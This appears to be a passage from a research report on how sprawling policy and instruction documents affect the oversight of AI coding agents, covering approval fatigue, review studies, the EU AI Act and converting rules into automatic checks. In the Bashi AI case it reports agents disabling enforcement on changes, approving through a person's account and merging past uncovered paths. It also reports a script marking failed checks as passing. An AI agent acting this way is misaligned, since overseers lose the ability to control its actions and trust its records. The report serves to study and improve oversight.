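Smaller violations of current rules are common. Huang and colleagues tested 12 models on realistic coding tasks, and the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. When a rule prohibited something or set a limit, the models broke it 20.8% of the time. Most of the rules were far less important than a ban on deleting data. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model judged most of the results, and it agreed with a second AI judge only 62% of the time in a small sample.

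After an incident, a team should therefore compare the agent's actions with the text it had loaded. If the actions match an outdated line, as they do in the payment team's case, the team should correct the line and look for other lines that the same change affected. If the agent broke a rule that was correct, rewriting the document is unlikely to be enough, and the team should remove the agent's ability to take that action.

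The agent's messages may not show which of these happened. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents mentioned the instruction file before using an old location in only 2 of 133 runs. Somebody reading the log would see that the agent went to the wrong folder, but not why. To find the cause, the team needs a copy of the instructions from when the session began.

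## Checking whether people can still oversee agents by these documents

A copy of an agent's instructions helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can tell which instruction applied to a given action. Research on human review shows that people approve most of what agents ask to do and often miss errors that cause no visible failure. But none of the studies below varied the number of documents reviewers worked with, so they don't directly measure how documentation sprawl affects oversight. An organization can make its own estimate by giving several people the same logged actions and asking which rule governed each one.

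### Three jobs for one document

An overseer can use a governing document as the standard for judging an agent's action, as part of the record of what somebody authorized, or as evidence for auditors and regulators. The payment team's eight-page policy is better suited to some of these uses than others.

| Job | Question it should answer | What it requires | How the old policy performs |
|---|---|---|---|
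| Standard | Should the agent have run this command? | One current rule that applies to the action | Badly, because the undo command is out of date |
| Record of authorization | Who allowed this, and when? | The person, the decision and the version they approved | Partly, because it shows who saved the file but not what they checked |
| Evidence | Does the team work the way it claims to? | Traces of the work itself, such as logs | Weakly, because it shows that a policy exists but not that anybody follows it |

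Keeping documents as evidence can also conflict with using them as a standard for agents. An auditor may need last year's version of the policy to judge last year's releases, while an agent should see only the current one. If a team keeps both in the folder its agent searches, the auditor has the evidence, but the agent may apply the outdated policy.

### How one action can both comply and violate

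Suppose the payment team's deployment policy says, "If a release causes payment failures, undo it within five minutes." A separate database policy says, "Two people must approve every change to the live database." At 2 a.m., a release that added a column to a database table causes payments to fail. Undoing the release removes the column, which changes the live database.

If the agent undoes the release in four minutes without approval, it complies with the deployment policy but violates the database policy. If it waits 40 minutes for two people to wake up and approve, it complies with the database policy but violates the deployment policy. A reviewer who opens only one of the policies will reach a confident answer in either case. Worse, a reviewer who knows the outcome can pick the policy that fits it.

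The conflict damages the other two jobs less visibly. If a different manager approved each policy, the agent had authority both to act and to wait. An auditor who checks only that the company has a deployment policy and a database policy will miss the conflict between them. The agent may not mention it either. Codex rarely mentioned such problems in the experiment with stale conventions. Adding one sentence to the policies would resolve the conflict: "In an outage, the five-minute rule takes priority, and two people must review the database change the next morning."

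### Attention to individual approvals

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

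Employees may be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own code to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is so low that employees could be several times as careful and still miss many dangerous commands.

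Claude Code users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those it presents for approval. Plans may get more attention because they are less frequent and easier to read than commands, or they may contain more that users want to change. The figure doesn't show whether users reject the right plans.

Experienced users approve fewer steps individually. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, that share is over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That can be better oversight than approving every step, but only if errors are visible.

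In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 31.8% of respondents reported paying less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times, and 50.5% reported setting limits in advance through configuration or skills. The second group relies partly on written instructions instead of watching the agent, so an error in the instructions matters more.

These results are about reviewers' attention and don't measure the effect of sprawl. A permission prompt shows a command without the policy that governs it, and a team with 500 documents may see no more prompts than a team with five. Sprawl would make reviewing prompts harder if a reviewer with a few seconds for each one also had to search hundreds of pages for the relevant rule, but that is an inference.

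### Attention to finished work

People can still check an agent's result after it has worked for an hour without interruption. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence that did.

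The payment team's reviewer faced something like a silent defect, because nothing signaled an error. But the experiment had participants judge code and didn't test whether people notice that a document is out of date.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing an agent against a specification. In the last of its three user studies of an agent that answers questions by operating a computer, participants were explicitly shown the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Stating the requirements clearly may therefore save reviewers time without making their verdicts more reliable.

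Records from software projects show what happens outside experiments, mostly through pull requests.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) | Merged with no human review, average per project | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) | Reviewed only by AI, among reviewed pull requests | 57.6% | 52.9% |
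| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Reviewed only by people, among reviewed pull requests | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) | Approved by an account other than the author's | 35% | 53% |

The last row covers 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests in five repositories. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's, which contradicts the idea that people approve agents' work without scrutiny. Among pull requests with no outside approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of people's, mostly because human authors merged their own. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

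More rounds of review could mean closer reading or worse code. A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting. Researchers also disagree about what counts as independent review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review* points out that the person who gave the agent the task is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool.

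### When the record shows an account instead of a person

An approval record can fail even when the rule behind it is short and current. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such a case at Bashi AI, a London financial software start-up where Manji is technical lead. Bashi was preparing for SOC 2, a voluntary audit of a company's security controls by an accounting firm. The company's rule required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main version of the code.

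From October 3 to October 16, 2026, all 263 changes other than routine bot updates had such an approval and had passed the required check. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but neither Manji nor the platform recorded which were which.

Manji also recalculated from the raw records whether each change had met the rule, instead of relying on the platform's enforcement. In the preceding transition week, agents had turned off enforcement for individual changes, and a script had recorded failed checks as passing. In mid-October, an agent merged a chain of pull requests in under a minute through parts of the repository that the rule didn't cover.

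This is one company's account of itself, and it isn't a case of sprawl, since everybody knew the rule. Pruning documents would not have fixed the record of authorization. Manji recommends recording who made the decision separately from which account submitted it, and keeping agents' login credentials away from the controls meant to restrain them. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon's response to its March outages included more reviews by senior engineers. Such reviews also need a separate record of who made the decision.

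### Paper compliance

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not those structures make the work more efficient. If an expected structure gets in the way of the work, an organization can separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The formal rules stay on file, but employees work in their own way and managers avoid inspecting too closely.

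Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditors often examine an organization's system of controls instead of the work itself, which gives the organization a reason to produce whatever is easy to audit. For example, an auditor can more easily check that a procedure is signed than that the night shift follows it.

Both arguments are much older than AI drafting, but they suggest a way it could do harm. AI makes it faster to write a formal procedure but not to change how people work, so the gap between procedure and practice may widen. Agents also make that gap more dangerous, because employees usually know which policies exist only for the auditor, while an agent that loads such a policy has no reason to treat it differently from the others.

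#### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for a client of Delve, accused the compliance software start-up of producing fake compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company supplied made-up board minutes and wrote auditors' conclusions for them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes a further allegation that conclusions existed before the audit period had ended. According to Analytics Drift, the central claim was that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical.

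Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that shared standards make similar wording normal, and that its templates are starting points for customers to revise. In a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologized for falling short of the company's own standards and offered customers free repeat audits. Kaushik also announced a halt to automation that interacts with audits, and attributed the accusations to a cyberattack and a smear campaign.

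The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in April that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve. One of the founders called this "parting ways". At that point, the dispute still consisted of allegations and denials.

The case is weaker evidence about AI drafting than it first appears, because the accuser describes the product as "practically devoid of any real AI". Delve disputes that too, but the policies at issue were ready-made templates. The most relevant detail is DeepDelver's admission that the client company adopted the policies knowing they were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a whole week. AI drafting creates the same temptation whenever people can accept a text with a click but would need days to correct it.

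### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires some documents for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A coding agent that releases payment software probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an agent that decides who gets a loan could.

The Act sets three duties for the companies that provide such systems:

- **Technical documentation (Article 11):** The provider must write it before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and use it to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.
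- **Quality management (Article 17):** The provider must have a quality management system, documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. It has to cover matters such as testing, data management, incident reporting and who is accountable for what.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

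Organizations that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. A separate duty to support employees' knowledge of AI already applies.

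The first two duties will give providers more documents to maintain. Providers can't meet the third by writing alone, because it concerns what people are able to do. A procedure for employees to stop the system is no help if its stop command is as outdated as the payment team's undo command.

### Whether required documents improve oversight or displace it

Without a written standard, a reviewer can judge an agent's work only by personal opinion. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the change, and an up-to-date policy can provide that. Preparing for an audit also led Manji to find out who had really been approving changes, which an organization with no obligation to show its records might never have checked.

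The opposing argument is that maintaining documents takes time away from oversight. Suppose an audit requires the payment team and neighboring teams to maintain 30 more procedures, each needing a two-hour review every six months. That is ten hours a month, a quarter of the 40 hours in the earlier model. If checking one logged action takes ten minutes, those ten hours would be enough to check 60. The documents displace oversight if checking those 60 actions would have revealed more than maintaining the procedures does.

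Which effect is larger probably depends on what the auditor asks for. If the auditor asks only to see a policy, an organization can pass by having one, and AI can draft it with very little effort. It is much harder to use text alone to satisfy an auditor who asks to see ten actions, the rule that governed each and the person who allowed it. Requiring documents is therefore most likely to improve oversight when organizations must also show evidence that they use them, although no study here compares the two kinds of audit.

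### Letting AI read the documents

If people can't read everything, an AI model could read it for them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that structured sign-offs by agents should replace human approval. These sign-offs can include test coverage, security scans and an account of the agent's reasoning. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's experiment, in which an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and its performance didn't decline over long sessions.

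However, the check looks for dangerous actions, not violations of a company's policies. The benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) is a closer match. It tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't report, including departures from its specification, and point to the evidence. A monitor that does this well would let a reviewer go straight to the relevant lines of a log.

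A second reviewer adds little protection if it misses the same things as the first. Readers can use Anthropic's published totals to work out how much its testers and its automated check missed the same things.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the AI check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognize. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89.0% that the check stopped alone.

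Two AI models, or two sessions of the same model, may overlap even more. Suppose an AI tool makes an error in 10% of the procedures it drafts, and an AI reader misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent of how the errors arose, 2% of procedures still contain an error after review. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reader shares, it misses all of those, and the figure triples:

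0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.06

These numbers are invented, but the payment team's old undo script could cause such an error, because a model that drafts the policy and a model that audits it would both find the script in the code. A different model might make the same mistake, so giving the reader different evidence matters more. One example is the log of the last release that somebody successfully undid.

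*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers should therefore reach their own verdict on an important action before reading the AI's. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A test with three reviewers

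An organization can test whether its documents still work as a standard in about a day. It chooses ten actions from its agents' logs, including some routine ones, some that involve money or live systems, and at least three that somebody already suspects broke a rule. Three people who may have to review such actions then work through them separately, using the full collection of documents. For each action, they write down:

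- the rule that governs it, with the document and line, or "no rule"
- whether the action complied
- how many minutes it took to decide

"No rule" has to be an option because documents often leave gaps, such as the lack of security rules in most instruction files.

Each action gives three pairs of reviewers to compare. If all three name the same rule, three pairs match. If two do, one pair matches. Suppose the payment team gets these invented results:

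| Rules named | Actions | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 4 | 12 |
| Two the same | 4 | 4 |
| All different | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 16 of 30 (53%) |

So two reviewers looking at the same action will judge it by the same rule only a little more than half the time.

Agreement on whether the actions complied can look much better and mean less. Suppose all three reviewers approve eight actions, and for each of the other two, one reviewer objects. Then 26 of the 30 pairs match, or 87%. But the reviewers answered "complied" 28 times out of 30, so most matches would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa and related measures correct for this:

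kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is (28/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.876, so kappa is (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about −0.07. The reviewers agreed no more often than two people who each approve 28 of 30 at random. Jarmak gives a less extreme example, in which 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.44. The team should rely mainly on whether the reviewers named the same rules, because two people are unlikely to pick the same line from 120 documents by chance.

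The time reviewers take per action shows whether they could do this regularly. If the median is 11 minutes and the agent completes 400 tasks a month with one important action each, checking every action would take about 73 hours a month. Checking one in twenty would take under four hours. Very short times and low agreement together suggest that people are answering from memory without opening the documents.

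Reviewers can agree on a rule that is wrong. All three might name the old undo command because the policy states it clearly. The owner of each rule therefore has to confirm afterwards whether it is still current. Ten actions are also a small sample. Even if all three reviewers agree on every one, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%.

To test whether sprawl is the cause, the team can give the same ten actions to three other reviewers, with a smaller collection that leaves out duplicate, outdated and irrelevant documents. If the second group agrees more often or decides faster, the extra documents probably hindered the first group, though the team would need more reviewers to rule out a difference between the groups themselves. A larger version of this comparison would provide the direct evidence missing from the studies of human review. According to *Human oversight of agentic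 systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to explore how people oversee AI in real workplaces.

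## Removing documents and replacing rules with automatic checks

A team with more documents than it can maintain has five choices for each one: delete it, merge it with another, correct it, convert it to an automatic check, or keep it with an owner and an expiry date. Deleting saves the most upkeep but is risky when nobody remembers why a rule exists. AI tools can search a huge collection for candidates for deletion with very little effort. When San Francisco used one to find outdated reporting requirements, people still had to judge each requirement, and the city took more than a year to approve the changes.

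### Five choices for each document

The order matters because a team that starts by correcting everything will spend hours improving documents it should have deleted.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How a wrong choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The thing it describes is gone, or agents do the right thing without it | An old mistake returns, or somebody writes the same rule again |
| Merge | Several documents cover the same subject | People follow a rule that was meant for another team |
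| Correct | People or agents still need the information | The same line is wrong again a few months later |
| Convert to a check | A program can recognize a violation | Staff keep adding exceptions, or violations continue while the check passes |
| Keep, with an owner and an expiry date | The rule still matters and takes judgment to apply | The owner renews it every time without reading it |

A team can test whether agents need a rule by removing it and checking whether they still behave correctly. *Editing Agent Instructions*, a guide to maintaining the instruction files of the open-source project verl-omni, recommends such a test before anyone adds a rule, and the test can also help with old rules. Low use is weaker evidence that a document is unnecessary, because some procedures are only for emergencies.

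Merging documents can resolve contradictions as well as remove duplicates. If the payment team combined its deployment and database policies, someone would have to decide whether the agent may undo a release at night without two approvals.

Correcting a line is better than deleting it when a task needs the information, as with pyflow's test command. If a line keeps going out of date, the team can replace it with a way to look up the information. The verl-omni guide recommends giving the command that retrieves a value instead of the value itself.

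A document normally stops being in force on its expiry date unless its owner renews it, and the system can then remove the file from the folder that agents load. If the owner of a safety rule doesn't renew it, the rule should stay in force and the system should warn the owner's manager. Otherwise, one missed reminder would switch off a safeguard.

### Rules whose reasons nobody remembers

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67% went in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file, so developers probably had not judged them one by one.

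The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely developers were to delete it. If they mainly deleted outdated instructions, they should have deleted older ones more often. Chakrabarti concludes that developers forget why an instruction is there and are then afraid to remove it. Only 0.9% of instructions came with a recorded reason. A statistical model of the alternative explanation, that bad instructions are deleted early and good ones survive, fit the data poorly.

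When a team has forgotten why an instruction exists, testing can't fully replace knowing the reason. Suppose agents have one instruction never to log card numbers and another to mask all payment data. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other still protects the card numbers. A team that tests them separately will conclude that both are unnecessary, delete both and cause a leak. To rule out every such overlap, it would have to test every combination of instructions. The median file in the study had 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion combinations.

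Chakrabarti also tested whether recorded reasons make pruning safer. The test used files from 11 projects whose developers had at some point cut those files drastically. An AI model reconstructed the reasons from each project's history, and two AI judges then scored agents' work on 680 task-instruction pairs.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
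| Before the developers' rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by AI without reasons | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by AI with reasons | 92 | 44.2% |

Without reasons, the AI removed only 6% of the instructions, but agents did about as badly as they did after the drastic rewrite. With reasons, it removed 17% with no apparent harm. The test was small and Chakrabarti ran it only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

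Still, recording a reason takes one line. The payment team could add to its refund rule: "The old code sometimes charges customers twice. Delete this rule when the old billing folder is gone." Chakrabarti also advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety rules from automatic pruning.

### OpenAI's move from a manual to a map

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, February 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including the documentation and the first AGENTS.md. The team grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests, and produced roughly a million lines of code. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. Hundreds of employees have used the product.

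The team first put its guidance in one large AGENTS.md, which Lopopolo says failed for four reasons:

- It took up space in the context window that the agent needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents.
- It presented so many rules as important that agents copied nearby code instead of following them.
- Its rules went out of date, and people stopped maintaining them.
- Programs couldn't easily check a single block of text for missing subjects, outdated passages or owners.

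The replacement is an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that points to a documents folder with separate places for design decisions, product specifications, reference material, and current and completed plans. An index records whether each design document has passed verification. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current, linked to each other and correctly structured. An agent runs regularly to find text that no longer matches how the code behaves and propose corrections. When a written rule doesn't work, the team turns it into code, with an error message that includes instructions for the agent to fix the violation.

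The engineers also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Background agents now look for departures from the team's principles and propose small fixes. People can review most of these in under a minute, and the system then merges them automatically. So short a review may be enough for a small code change. But a wrong correction to an instruction could affect every later session, and given how often people approve dangerous commands, a one-minute review is weak protection against it.

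This is a company's report on its own product, with no comparison group. The team changed several things at once, so it's unclear which changes helped. The report also includes no test of the idea that a long file crowds out the task, and McMillan's experiment on file length gives some reason to doubt that idea. Lopopolo doesn't say how many documents the team deleted, and the new folder may well hold more text than the old file did.

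In *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published six days later, Böckeler (2026) notes that OpenAI has an interest in convincing people that AI can maintain code. Böckeler also notes that all the measures concern the code's internal quality, and that the account doesn't explain how the team verified what the product does. To Böckeler, building these tools looked like far more work than maintaining a few rules files, and an older project that adopted them could get more alerts than its team could handle. In Ghimire and Damian's audit, existing code sometimes broke a new rule in dozens of places, which supports the concern about alerts.

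### Turning a written rule into a check

"Client code must not import server code" is a typical rule for a website. Client code runs in the visitor's browser. Server code runs on the company's own computers and may contain passwords, so a client file that imports it could expose them. A developer can turn the rule into a check in six steps:

1. Translate the words into folders, such as `src/client` and `src/server`.
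2. Decide what counts as an import. Some imports borrow only a description of the data and disappear before the code runs, so the team may want to allow them.
3. List the exceptions, such as a folder of code that both sides share.
4. Write an error message that explains what to do instead.
5. Run the check on the existing code. If 12 files already break the rule, fix them or list them as temporary exceptions, so that the check blocks only new violations.
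6. Add a deliberate violation to confirm that the check catches it, then remove the violation and run the check on every change.

The team can then shorten the written rule to the reason for it. The team may not have to write the program, because *import/no-restricted-paths*, a ready-made check for JavaScript code, has settings for the two folders, the exceptions and the message. The check's documentation uses the same example.

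Translating a written rule into one a program can check is the step most likely to go wrong. Ghimire and Damian's program reported 51 times that a rule had been broken from the start, and 18 of those reports were false alarms. In 15 of the 18, the program's version of the rule didn't match the original sentence. Ghimire and Damian also cite a test in which ten tools detected an average of 77% of the dependencies in sample code, so passing a check doesn't prove that the code follows the rule.

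Checks also need upkeep. If somebody renames `src/server` to `src/backend`, the check may find no imports from the old folder and approve every change. A reader might notice an outdated folder name in a written rule, but few people look at a check that passes. The check should report an error if a folder it names is missing.

A check works best when it blocks changes that break the rule. In one industrial study that Ghimire and Damian cite, developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months. In another project, a check ran automatically as developers added code, and they fixed the violations before each release.

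### Converting a whole instruction file

Sharma's tool, ContextCov, converts entire instruction files into automatic checks. An AI model first restates each instruction using the headings above it, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. AI models then write a check for each instruction. Some checks stop a forbidden command before it runs, while others report the file and line where the code breaks a rule.

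Sharma tested the tool on 300 programming tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent always had the instruction file. It got either no feedback, up to five rounds of comments from an AI reviewer, or up to five rounds of results from the checks.

| | Instruction file only | With AI reviewer | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
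| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The result in the first row is biased in favor of the checks, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to score the result. The second row is better evidence, since separate tests determined whether the agent had solved the task. The gain of about 4 points over the instruction file alone is statistically significant. Extra attempts don't explain the gain, because using the AI reviewer for just as many rounds brought no improvement.

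The tool also interprets vague rules strictly. The rule "Use pnpm" makes it block three rival tools everywhere, even if the developer meant it for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct such false alarms by making the rule more precise, but each correction takes time.

### Rules that resist conversion

The ContextCov checks that need an AI model's judgment, about 12% of the total, only issue warnings. Sharma gives an example from Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, whose instructions forbid one component from using another's stored settings. A program can't reliably tell which component a setting belongs to.

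The true share of such rules is probably higher, because many of Sharma's instructions came from the settings of existing automatic checkers and were already easy to check. Many dependency rules in files from real projects were too vague for Ghimire and Damian's program. Treude and Baltes also note that team conventions are hard to turn into code searches.

Many rules are partly convertible, including most of the payment team's:

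| Rule | What a program can check | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Client code must not import server code | Whether a forbidden import exists | Whether an exception is justified |
| Two people must approve a database change | Whether two accounts approved it | Whether two people read it |
| Undo a release that causes payment failures | Whether failures exceed a set level | Whether the release caused them |
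| Tell customers about serious errors | Whether a message went out within a day | Which errors are serious |

When only part of a rule can be checked automatically, the team should convert that part and keep the rest as text with an owner. Converting the whole rule can defeat its purpose. If a manager replaces "explain unusual code" with a check that every function has a comment, agents can pass it by writing comments that explain nothing.

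### AI-assisted repeal in San Francisco

*Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's RegLab helped the San Francisco City Attorney's Office search 16 million words of city laws and resolutions with an AI tool. They first used it to count the city's boards and commissions, because nobody at City Hall knew how many there were. The tool found all 113 on the office's list and more than 30 others. Apolitical, a website for public servants, puts the cost of that search at 86 cents, compared with an estimated $3,000 by hand.

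The office then used the tool to find every report that city departments had to produce.

| Stage | Reporting requirements |
|---|---|
| Found by the AI tool | 528 |
| Open to change by the city's legislature and reviewed by people | 488 |
| Deleted or consolidated | 174 |

City lawyers asked the responsible department about each of the 488 reports. Some departments learned of reports they hadn't known they owed. Others defended reports that looked obsolete but still helped with oversight, which nobody could have learned from the legal text. The figure of 174 may be slightly too high, because it is about 36% of the 488, close to the 35% in the original proposal, even though legislators restored several reports before the final vote.

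The Planning Department was not producing about half of its recurring reports, and it knew of no complaints. One report it did produce overstated evictions by 1,600 homes, or roughly 40%, apparently without anyone noticing. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody reads such reports, but it could also mean that the city should pay more attention to evictions.

#### A 362-page change

The lawyers put all the changes into one 362-page ordinance. Mission Local (2026) reported in June that the legislature's clerk, Angela Calvillo, had trouble working out what some passages changed, and that the official summary omitted some changes. One legislator, Myrna Melgar, ran the text through Claude to understand it. Many deletions were uncontroversial, such as dropping a report on newspaper racks that the city had already removed. But Melgar asked whether the city still needed to track pay equality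 between women and men.

The legislature postponed the vote by two weeks, restored reports on domestic violence, sexual harassment and help for small businesses, and then passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4. According to Mission Local (2026), the final version reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years, despite objections that yearly audits protect civil liberties. That change was a policy choice and had little to do with obsolete text. Departments had made the initial decisions about their own reports, which may be why the list included some useful ones. A company that removes procedures should therefore consult the people who rely on a document as well as those who maintain it.

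Ho and colleagues, who built the tool, respond that people had reviewed each item before the lawyers combined them, and that making changes one at a time is too slow. A 2023 ordinance meant to reduce reporting removed two requirements and added one. Expiry dates hadn't solved the problem either. The legislature's rules call for most advisory bodies to have an end date, but a civil grand jury found in 2024 that more than three-quarters had none. A compromise would be to put clearly obsolete items in one package and vote separately on anything somebody still uses.

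Drafting the ordinance took about two months, but passing it took another 13. The speed of the search is therefore a poor predictor of how long a cleanup will take. But skipping the human review is risky. Ho and colleagues cite a trial at the US housing department in which an AI tool misread the law and wrongly reported that some rules went beyond it.

Comparable figures from companies are hard to find. OpenAI's account comes closest, but it doesn't include the number of documents found, reviewed or removed. A manager can repeal a procedure faster because it doesn't need a public vote, but the company may have no clerk to object when nobody can follow the changes.

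### Sorting 100 documents

Suppose a department has 100 governing documents and wants to review each one twice a year. Each review takes two hours, so the department needs 400 hours a year. It has only 20 hours a month, or 240 a year, which is enough for 60 documents by the capacity formula. The table shows the result of sorting the documents. All figures are invented.

| Choice | Documents | One-time hours to sort | Yearly review hours before | Yearly review hours after |
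|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Merge into 8 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| Correct | 15 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Convert to checks | 10 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Keep | 30 | 60 | 120 | 84 |
| Total | 100 | 235 | 400 | 222 |

The merged documents are longer, so each review takes three hours. Each automatic check takes three hours of work a year to handle false alarms, exceptions and updates. The department keeps 30 documents. It gives 18 of them an expiry date a year away because they rarely change, but the other 12 still need a review every six months. The corrected documents also get owners and expiry dates, but they take as long to review as before.

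The department ends up with 53 documents and 10 checks, which need 222 of its 240 review hours each year. Sorting takes 235 hours, nearly a full year of review time, so the department should start with the deletions, which take 25 hours and save 100 every year. Converting rules into checks takes 60 hours and saves only 10 a year, so it is worthwhile mainly where a violation would do serious harm.

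Some deletions will be mistakes. In the first year, deleting a document saves four hours of reviews and takes one hour to decide, for a net saving of three hours. If one deletion in 20 is wrong, deleting is worthwhile that year as long as repairing a mistake takes less than 60 hours (3 ÷ 0.05). Mistakenly deleting a duplicate travel policy would take far less time than that to repair, but mistakenly deleting a rule against logging card numbers would take more.

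The department has 18 hours a year to spare, enough for four new documents at four hours each. It could draft those in an afternoon with an AI tool. After that, it will need a rule like the one in verl-omni's checklist, under which anyone who adds an instruction checks whether they have removed or combined something to make room.
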